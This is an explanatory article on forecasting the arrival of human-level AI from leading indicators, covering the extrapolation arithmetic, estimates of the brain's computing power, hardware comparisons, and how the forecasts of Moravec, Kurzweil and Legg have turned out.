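# Neuroscience milestones and benchmark trends as leading indicators of AI progress

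## What a leading indicator is and how it produces a date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually spread their probability over many years and quote the median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Evidence for timelines has come from neuroscience, because the brain already has the abilities in question, and from the measured progress of AI itself.

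The date depends heavily on which outcome the forecaster chooses. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047. The median for "full automation of labor", which many readers would consider nearly the same thing, was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also separate three moments that people confuse: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when businesses use it; and when the economy visibly changes. These moments can be decades apart. Productivity gains in American manufacturing, for example, came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electric power.

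A leading indicator is a quantity that people can measure now and that changes before the outcome they want to forecast. The term comes from the study of business cycles, where building permits are a standard example because a builder takes out a permit before hiring workers and buying bricks. Forecasters look for leading indicators of human-level AI because they have no past arrivals from which to calculate an average waiting time, and they can't measure the outcome itself before it occurs.

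### Indicators from the brain and indicators from AI

A neuron is a nerve cell that sends a signal when the signals it receives from other cells add up to enough. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. If each signal at a synapse counts as a calculation, one can estimate the brain's computing speed and forecast when computers will match it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. He got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second and expected that speed to cost $1,000 by around 2023. Other forecasters have started from the computation needed to train a brain-like system, or have followed progress on connectomes, which are maps of neurons and the synapses between them.

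To compare brains with machines, forecasters need a common unit, and most use the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP per second measure speed; *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens them to a stock and a flow. The two are easy to confuse, and Sarma and colleagues at one point describe training compute in FLOP per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. It would need about three years to perform the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

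That last figure is an example of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, which is the most watched input among the AI indicators. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens and adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the text better. By the usual count, given in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token to run the text through the model and another 4 to work backward and find how each parameter should change, for a total of 6. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

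The AI indicators also include measures of what trained models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* includes SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, and FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Some researchers instead track a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

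### The calculation

Nearly all forecasts in both families come down to the same piece of arithmetic. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes it for training compute: find out how fast the available compute is growing and how much AGI would take, and the date follows. In symbols, let the indicator stand at I₀ today and grow by a factor g each year, so that after t years it stands at I₀ × g^t. Call the threshold T, the value at which the forecaster expects the outcome. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

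t = log(T / I₀) / log(g)

An indicator that doubles every year and has to grow a thousandfold will get there in log(1,000) / log(2) years, or about ten.

Suppose the forecaster has the growth rate right, but the true threshold is 1,000 times higher than assumed. A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings, so the threshold is reached ten doubling times later than forecast. That delay is about 15 years if the indicator doubles every 18 months, and about 3.3 years if it doubles every 4 months. The delay is the same whether the original date was five years away or fifty. Overestimating today's value by a factor of 1,000 has the same effect, because T and I₀ enter the formula only as a ratio.

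| Doubling time | Growth per year | Shift if threshold is off by 10 | Off by 1,000 | Off by 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.6× | 5.0 years | 14.9 years | 29.9 years |
| 12 months | 2× | 3.3 years | 10.0 years | 19.9 years |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 1.9 years | 5.8 years | 11.6 years |
| 4 months | 8× | 1.1 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

Kurzweil argued that even if his estimate of the brain's capacity were wrong by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), his dates would move by relatively few years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, argues similarly that with time horizons doubling about every seven months, a tenfold measurement error changes the arrival date by only around two years. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if growth continues at the same pace through the extra orders of magnitude and such a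 threshold exists. If a lack of brain-equivalent hardware is not what has held AI back, a better estimate of the brain's capacity will not correct the date.

A wrong growth rate shifts the forecast date in proportion to the distance left to the threshold. According to Astral Codex Ten, two well-known forecasts, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020 and Tom Davidson in 2023, had effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) growing about 3.6-fold a year, but later data put the figure at 10.7-fold. Over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the slower rate takes about 22 years and the faster one about 12. Over a single order of magnitude, the same mistake shifts the date by less than a year, whereas a thousandfold error in the threshold still shifts it by nearly three years even at the faster rate. So forecasters should worry mostly about the growth rate when the threshold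 is remote, and about whether they have the right threshold when they think it is close.

Growth rates are also less certain than a straight line on a logarithmic chart makes them look. Kurzweil estimated that the computing speed a given sum would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. METR found that fitting its trend to only the 2024 and 2025 data moved the predicted date for month-long tasks about 2.5 years earlier, a larger shift than the tenfold measurement error would cause. A growth rate can also fall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute, have held across six orders of magnitude of model size but are regularities in past data and may fail beyond it.

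Because g and T are both uncertain, a forecaster needs to enter a range of values for each to get a range of dates. Entering a single value makes the result look more certain than it is. According to Astral Codex Ten, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research raised this objection to Cotra's model.

The formula can't be applied directly to benchmark scores, because a percentage cannot keep doubling. One common assumption is that the score follows an S-shaped logistic curve over time. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) then grow by a constant factor each year, so the formula can be applied to the odds instead. A rise in the score from 50% to 90% takes the odds from 1 to 9, which is a little over three doublings.

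### Five tests of a leading indicator

The formula accepts any growing quantity. One could put in the monthly number of AI papers, pick a threshold out of the air, and a date would come out. Economists had a similar problem with recessions, for which they had hundreds of statistical series to choose from, and they dealt with it by writing down what a good indicator should be like. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, built on a list from 1938 and graded 122 series on six criteria, with up to 100 points for each. They admitted that the weights were a matter of judgment, but thought that explicit judgments were easier for others to correct. Adapted to AI timelines, their criteria suggest five tests:

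1. The indicator moves before the outcome.
2. It has a causal link to the outcome.
3. Forecasters know its threshold.
4. Researchers measure it often.
5. Its past forecasts came true.

Whether an indicator moves first depends on the outcome it is used to predict. Business use of AI may well rise before national productivity does, but it comes after AI first has the ability that businesses are using. The length of the lead matters too, and a short record can give a misleading estimate of it. Moore and Shiskin describe the unemployment rate of married men, which had turned an average of 15 months before business-cycle peaks, but that average was based on two peaks. Related series with a longer history suggested that the usual lead was closer to four months. Few AI series have a long history; the time-horizon data, for example, begin in 2019.

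Moore and Shiskin treated the causal link as the one indispensable criterion, because an indicator that people understand is more likely to keep working. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, proposes such a link for the brain family by arguing that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. Kurzweil was more guarded and called the hardware necessary but not sufficient, because the organization of the software still had to be found. For AI benchmarks, the dispute is over what the scores measure. Epoch AI points out that someone who doubts that scores track progress toward AGI may hold long timelines without expecting scores to rise slowly. Links can also weaken over time. Levanon, Ozyildirim and colleagues (2012), in *Comprehensive Benchmark Revisions of The Conference Board Leading Economic Index*, proposed replacing three components of the main American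 index of leading indicators because the structure of the economy had changed. In AI, developers may also train their models toward a popular benchmark, and the score then rises faster than the ability it was meant to measure.

The economists' list has no real counterpart to knowing the threshold. The economists were looking for a turn, up or down, which a series could signal at any level. A timeline needs a specific level, and that is often the weakest number in the forecast. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's date of 2045 as a hardware trend combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extended METR's trend to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, and got dates between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A month is easy to interpret,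 but they chose it without finding that anything in particular happens at that length.

Frequent measurement matters little for slow trends but a lot for fast ones. An indicator that doubles every four months grows eightfold between one annual reading and the next. Moore and Shiskin thought a series was of little use if it came out five or six months late, and Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. Faster signals are also noisier, though, because averaging several readings to remove noise delays when anyone can see a change of direction.

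The test of past forecasts is the hardest to apply. An economist can check an indicator against every recession on record, but there is no such record for human-level AI. Forecasters can only check indirectly, by looking at whether the indicator itself grew as forecast and whether smaller outcomes followed when it did. These two checks can give different results. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025 and found that the median forecast was close on most benchmark scores but only about half the true figure for the revenue of three leading AI companies. If an indicator crosses its threshold and no outcome follows, that is evidence that the threshold was too low or that the causal link never existed. Such a case resembles what Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, calls a false signal.

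Economists usually deal with unreliable indicators by combining several of them. Zarnowitz recommends this because different indicators fail under different conditions, provided that their errors are independent and they don't all measure the same thing. This condition matters more for AI timelines than forecasters tend to allow. Sarma and colleagues count it as a stronger signal that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved toward earlier dates. The agreement may strengthen the signal somewhat, but the experts and traders have been looking at the same benchmark charts and compute trends, so if those are misleading, all the forecasts will be wrong together.

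## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Forecasters who take their threshold from the brain need to know its computing power in FLOP per second. They can't measure this directly because neurons don't add and multiply stored numbers as chips do. Researchers instead estimate how many such operations a computer would need to do what the brain does. Estimates range from about 10^12 to more than 10^21 FLOP per second, and are far higher if the computer has to track individual molecules.

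In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed these estimates for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. He was looking for a number of operations that would be enough, though not necessarily the fewest possible, to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. He compared the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks would be enough to build a bridge like it, but a cleverer design might use fewer.

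### Counting signals at synapses

Most estimates start from the spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends out when it fires. A spike that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of that synapse. A computer can imitate this with one addition, by adding the synapse's strength to a running total. That suggests a simple product:

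FLOP per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses in total. If neurons fire once a second on average, and each spike requires one operation at every synapse it reaches, the brain performs roughly 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per second. The table starts from the lower figure and changes one assumption at a time.

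| Assumption changed | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| None (10^14 synapses, 1 spike per second, 1 FLOP per spike) | 10^14 |
| 10^15 synapses | 10^15 |
| 0.1 spikes per second | 10^13 |
| 10 spikes per second | 10^15 |
| 200 calculations per second at each synapse, as Kurzweil assumed | 2 × 10^16 |
| 100 FLOP per spike | 10^16 |
| Every synapse updated each millisecond, spike or no spike | 10^17 |

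Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used similar rates for the whole brain. Carlsmith prefers 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, mainly because spikes use energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, allows an average of about 0.16 spikes per second. He found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Electrode recordings usually suggest higher rates, but they may over-represent the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all.

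A single addition per spike does not account for how the receiving cell responds over time or how the brain learns. The channels that a spike opens in the receiving cell take time to close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for modelling that response. Synapses also change strength as the brain learns. In artificial networks, the standard training method roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network, and several experts Carlsmith consulted thought that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover learning in the brain. Carlsmith uses 1 and 100 as his low and high figures.

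The last row of the table reflects a less obvious choice about when to count a synapse's computation. Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, so a synapse that receives one spike a second is updated a thousand times in that second. He regards the idle updates as an engineering inefficiency that better hardware could avoid, but concedes that a lot depends on this assumption.

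A computer must also work out when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second or more. A simplified model by Eugene Izhikevich needs 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane, needs about 10^17 FLOP per second for the same number. Carlsmith thinks this model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require, and uses 10^17 as his upper figure.

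He calls this approach the mechanistic method, and it gives an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He adds nothing for glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or for chemicals that diffuse between cells. Glia are about as numerous as neurons but use much less energy, and most of these other signals are slower or less precisely aimed than spikes.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started instead from a piece of nervous tissue whose job programmers could already do, at least in part. The retina, at the back of the eye, processes an image before sending it to the brain along roughly a million nerve fibres. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement in one small patch of an image took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten such detections a second for each fibre:

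1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

By his figures the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. He rounded this up to 100,000 and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Scaling by mass is debatable. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on which measure is used, the same retina calculation gives estimates for the brain from 10^12 to 10^15. The retina's weight is also uncertain, since Moravec used 0.02 grams and Sarpeshkar used 0.4 grams.

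The starting figure may also be much too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be and reacts when an expected flash doesn't come. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells. Two of these networks need roughly 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP per second for each cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaled up to the brain, they give 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. Carlsmith counts this as weak evidence for higher figures. He finds it surprising that the functions Moravec omitted would take 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as the ones Moravec included, and suspects that part of the gap is because reproducing a cell's exact output is harder than performing its function.

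Carlsmith calls this kind of scaling the functional method and also applies it to vision in the cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a program that labels photographs about as accurately as a person on a standard test, needs 10^9 FLOP per image. At ten images a second, roughly the pace at which people can recognize them, that is 10^10 FLOP per second. In his middle case, he multiplies this by 100 because people cope better with unfamiliar images, and assumes that the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second, but he admits that he more or less made up both adjustments. He is also unsure whether the percentage means anything, and compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces.

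### Limits from energy and communication

Landauer's principle puts a cap on the estimate that doesn't depend on knowing how neurons compute. It states that erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on at most about 20 watts, so it can erase no more than 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Adding two 8-bit numbers turns 16 bits into 8 and so erases at least 8. A computer with the brain's energy supply could therefore perform at most about 9 × 10^20 such additions per second. Each multiplication in present-day circuit designs erases about 512 bits, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 multiplications per second.

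These would be firm ceilings only if the brain computed the way chips do. In principle, a machine can compute while erasing almost no information, by keeping enough to run every step backward. Most of the experts Carlsmith cites still expected the true requirement to fall below the limit, probably by several orders of magnitude. The brain shows little sign of computing this efficiently, since a single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

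AI Impacts estimated how much the brain communicates rather than how much arithmetic it does. Engineers rate some supercomputers in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a machine can follow links through a very large network. In a brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversed edge. AI Impacts put the brain at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The few computers it compared had about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP per second. At that ratio, a computer that matched the brain's communication would have about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

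This is not an independent check on the synapse count, because it uses nearly the same inputs. AI Impacts' range for the brain equals 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses multiplied by 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. The method adds a conversion rate, which works out to about 600 FLOP per spike at a synapse. That rate reflects how engineers happened to balance computation and communication in their supercomputers, and it is not evidence that imitating a synapse takes 600 operations. Carlsmith discusses the communication method only briefly and did not vet its estimates.

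After considering all four methods, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and he gives a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. These are his personal degrees of confidence. His training is in philosophy, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned toward low figures. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 that some people quote as his estimate comes from the mechanistic method alone, so it leaves out the higher values he considers possible. Even that range spans more than 13 doublings, which is wide for an estimate used to predict a date.

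### Dendrites and the level of detail

The synapse-count estimate assumes that a neuron does little more than add up its inputs. But neurons receive most of their input on dendrites, branching fibres that can combine signals in complicated ways before anything reaches the cell body. Dendrites can also produce their own spikes, and in one set of recordings from living animals, they did so five to ten times as often as the cell bodies.

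In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues tried to gauge this complexity by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron, which they fed random inputs. Only a network with seven layers of 128 channels each predicted the model's spikes accurately to the millisecond. When they removed the currents from NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those receptors. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second. Running one for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second, which is 20,000 times the top of his mechanistic range.

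He takes the finding seriously but doesn't build on it. The researchers thought a smaller network might be enough, and theirs had to reproduce the cell's voltage and exact spike times, which may be more than the brain's tasks require. The computing needed to predict something also doesn't show how much computing the thing itself can do. Forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't be used as one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed to avoid this objection by teaching a living cortical neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures.

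Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that computation in dendrites would add little to the total, because their branching structure limits how many times a neuron can combine its inputs. For example, if a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at 1 FLOP each and then applies one nonlinear step that takes 10 FLOP, it uses 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, and the cell body adds the results and applies a final nonlinear step, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP.

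The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the computer already processes every input at every time step. Carlsmith's estimate counts computation only for inputs that receive a spike, which is about one in a thousand in a typical millisecond. He acknowledges that if the dendritic branches still need updating every millisecond, 100 of them per neuron could multiply the estimate by 100. Whether dendrites matter to the total therefore depends on how often a computer has to update them, which nobody knows.

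People also disagree about what the computer has to reproduce. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Their figures ran from 10^15 FLOP per second for a model of neuron populations to 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. Carlsmith illustrates the danger of choosing the wrong level with Nvidia's V100 chip, which engineers fully understand. It has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. An investigator who didn't know how the chip worked, and allowed one operation per transistor per tick, would conclude that replacing it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The chip performs about 10^14, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Synapses and spikes may likewise be too fine a level at which to describe what the brain does, or they may be too coarse,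 in which case a model built from them would fail however fast the computer was.

Researchers who want to reproduce the brain's mechanism deliberately choose models that need more computing power. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the brain because it has the same internal causes. A detailed scenario in the report divides each neuron into five compartments and applies Hodgkin–Huxley equations to them. Running this model of a human brain at normal speed would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, or 14,000 times the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain's abilities.

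Most of that gap comes from updating idle synapses rather than from the complexity of neurons. Synapses account for about 98% of the computation in the detailed scenario, which updates each of 170 trillion synapses every tenth of a millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. Each update takes about eight operations. Neurons account for the remaining 2%, or about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, which is close to the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

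### Comparison with current hardware

Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts commonly use as a unit of AI computing capacity, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, which matches Carlsmith's central figure for a whole brain. Newer chips are several times faster. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis started in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which have a combined rated speed of about 10^20 FLOP per second, and the largest sites are now bigger.

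| Estimate for one brain | FLOP per second | H100s at rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 0.1 |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 | 0.01 to 100 |
| AI Impacts, from communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 10 to 300 |
| Detailed simulation, five compartments per neuron | 1.4 × 10^19 | 14,000 |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 2 million |

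The last column divides each estimate by an H100's rated speed, so running these models would take more chips than it lists. An H100 reaches its rated speed only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers, which suits artificial neural networks but not brain simulations. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it performs about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so the detailed simulation would need roughly 200,000 chips instead of 14,000.

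Memory is a further obstacle. At one byte per synapse, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 graphics processor (GPU) holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the synapses alone would take 1,250 to 12,500 chips. Carlsmith assumes that memory is always sufficient, so he says his figures can't show which actual computers would match a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain are now memory capacity and the speed of the links between chips, rather than processing power. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that even the simplest model of a human brain would need about 20,000 GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data.

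In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a simulation that gives an idea of the penalty. According to Schons, it included all 86 billion neurons but only about 600 synapses for each, and it ran at 1/120 of the brain's speed on 14,000 GPUs. If its neurons needed about as much computation as Izhikevich's, the arithmetic for running them at the brain's speed would come to roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, the rated speed of a single H100.

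The comparison is more informative for AI that only has to match what the brain can do. It suggests that a large data centre has enough raw computing power to run a system as capable as a brain, unless the highest estimates for dendrites are right. It doesn't show that anyone knows how to write or train such a system. Training also takes far more computation than running the trained system. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Moravec and Kurzweil based their dates on the cost of hardware that could run a mind, whereas Cotra's later model used Carlsmith's figures to estimate the cost of training one.

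## Forecasts dated by when computers match the brain

A forecast of when computers will match the brain's computing power depends on the price of the computer, because the largest supercomputers reach a given speed many years before personal computers do. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

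Ten years later he raised the figure to 10^14 because, as he explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he had begun scaling up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec tracked cheap machines because he thought human-like machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Nobody, he reasoned, would tie up a $20 million computer to imitate one person when millions of actual people were available. Computing power had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s, and he expected home computers to match the brain before 2030.

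Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 was 200 times higher, but he expected computing power to grow faster, so he predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach his figure around 2023. He allowed a few more years for the software. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes his prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who converses with it in writing can't tell it from a person.

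In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, extrapolated the speed of the fastest supercomputers but gave no figure for the brain's computing power. He concluded that computing power would probably no longer hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. His dates therefore rest on his judgment of neuroscience and machine learning, since he thought the hardware was nearly sufficient.

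| Forecast | Brain, operations per second | Hardware | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 | Within about 50 years |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 machine before 2030 | "Around 2020", or within 50 years |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 machine by about 2023 | Turing test by 2029 |
| Legg, 2009 | None | Fastest supercomputer at 10^18 by 2020 | Most likely year 2025, mean 2028 |

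### How the hardware turned out

The supercomputer in Moravec's 1988 forecast arrived early. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second, and Moravec noted that several more expensive machines were already that fast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the year as 2008, which is at least four years too late, and credits Moravec with a nearly exact prediction.

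Whether Moravec's forecast for the personal computer was too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on what counts as an operation. Legg mentions a PC in 2009 whose two high-end graphics cards together performed about 10^13 FLOP per second. By 2017 a single $699 card, Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, matched that, 13 years ahead of Moravec's date. But Moravec rated computers by how fast they ran ordinary programs, and graphics cards are fast only when they can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A 16-core desktop processor running at five billion cycles a second, with each core completing four instructions per cycle, executes about 3 × 10^11 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his 1988 figure. Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the forecast "remarkably accurate", but it was more than a decade too pessimistic if graphics-card arithmetic counts and will probably prove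 too optimistic if only the instructions of ordinary programs do.

The first measure is more relevant because modern AI runs on graphics cards and their descendants. One of Moravec's readers, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen, suggested in 1998 that specialized chips might provide the necessary computing power sooner than general-purpose ones. Moravec thought such advantages tended not to last.

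Moravec's 1998 forecast also came true for graphics cards. Nvidia's RTX 5090 went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, about $1,000 in 1998 money, and performs about 10^14 FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic. In 1998, Moravec's colleagues had machines that performed about 5 × 10^8 operations per second. The increase is a factor of 200,000, or 17.6 doublings, which took 27 years at an average of about 18 months each. At the 12-month pace of the late 1990s, the same doublings would have finished in 2015, but his deadline was late enough to allow for the slowdown.

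Kurzweil's forecast had no such margin. The same card falls short of 2 × 10^16 by a factor of about 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, and by a factor of 50 to 100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. He had expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, but in the mid-2000s chipmakers lost the ability to make transistors smaller and faster without making the chip hotter.

Legg predicted supercomputer speeds well. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest in 2020, reached 4.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second on the LINPACK test, and the American Frontier passed 10^18 in 2022. He was too optimistic about desktops. *Halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009) describes a talk in which he assumed that desktop computers capable of 10^15 FLOP per second would be widely available by the early 2020s. That is ten times the speed of an RTX 5090 in 32-bit arithmetic.

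### Which date to hold Moravec to

People who grade Moravec's forecast of AI itself disagree about what he predicted. Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI for about 2010, when a supercomputer would match the brain. Carl Shulman, who has worked on AI forecasting, objected in a comment under the essay that this was a straw man. On Shulman's reading, Moravec expected human-level AI around the time brain-like amounts of computing became cheap enough for ordinary research and development, and knew that developing it would take far more computing than one brain uses in a lifetime. Shulman conceded in 2021 that AI's abilities were years behind Moravec's forecasts. He still thought the method looked good for such a hard problem, because an AI boom that used enormous amounts of computing had begun in roughly the range Moravec pointed to.

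Moravec's own statements support Shulman on 2010 but don't agree on another year. *Mind Children* seems to predict that machines will surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. In 1998 he told a correspondent that he was happy to keep "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". The 1998 paper compares human skills to a landscape that computing power is slowly flooding. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. He thought the water would cover the peaks within another half century. Gwern judges him by a date of roughly 2040. As of December 2026, the forecasts for 2010 and 2020 have failed, and the later dates have not arrived.

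AI has progressed unevenly. Models now prove hard theorems, write software and hold fluent conversations, and Moravec would have ranked conversation among the hardest abilities for machines. Robots are far behind. In 1998 he expected them to move and perceive as well as lizards by 2010. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) sets an imagined scene of general-purpose robots working in care homes in 2036. Moravec's forecasts look much better for intellectual work than for robots, even though he was a roboticist who expected intelligence to grow out of perception and movement.

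According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an account of a recent interview, he thinks his predictions have held up well, AI is broadly on track, and the rest won't take long. He admits he expected programmers to build advanced AI from modules written for particular functions, and did not foresee neural networks that learn their abilities from data.

### Do algorithms follow hardware?

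All these dates depend on a link between having enough hardware and knowing what to run on it. Moravec hypothesized that AI improves at about the pace at which AI researchers get faster computers. Legg describes two ways this could work. A faster computer lets researchers search through more candidate algorithms and succeed with a less efficient one.

Moravec's evidence came from machine vision. In his experience, a computer that executed a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) could follow a white line, one with 10 MIPS could track a patch of grey in a complicated image, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text needed programmers to specify the parts of each letter by hand, but at 100 MIPS such programs could learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples.

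The obvious objection was that computers had improved enormously since 1960 while AI had not. Moravec replied that AI researchers had not been using faster computers. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines they used stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets fell and more groups divided the money. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily from the 1950s until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

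Moravec also checked his brain figure against Deep Blue, but this check is less convincing. He rated the chess computer at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He had no independent measurement of that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) questioned the hypothesis itself. He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because these fields seemed to depend on computing power. They worked instead on problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and Moravec had not shown that faster machines would help with those. Hanson also asked whether one should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

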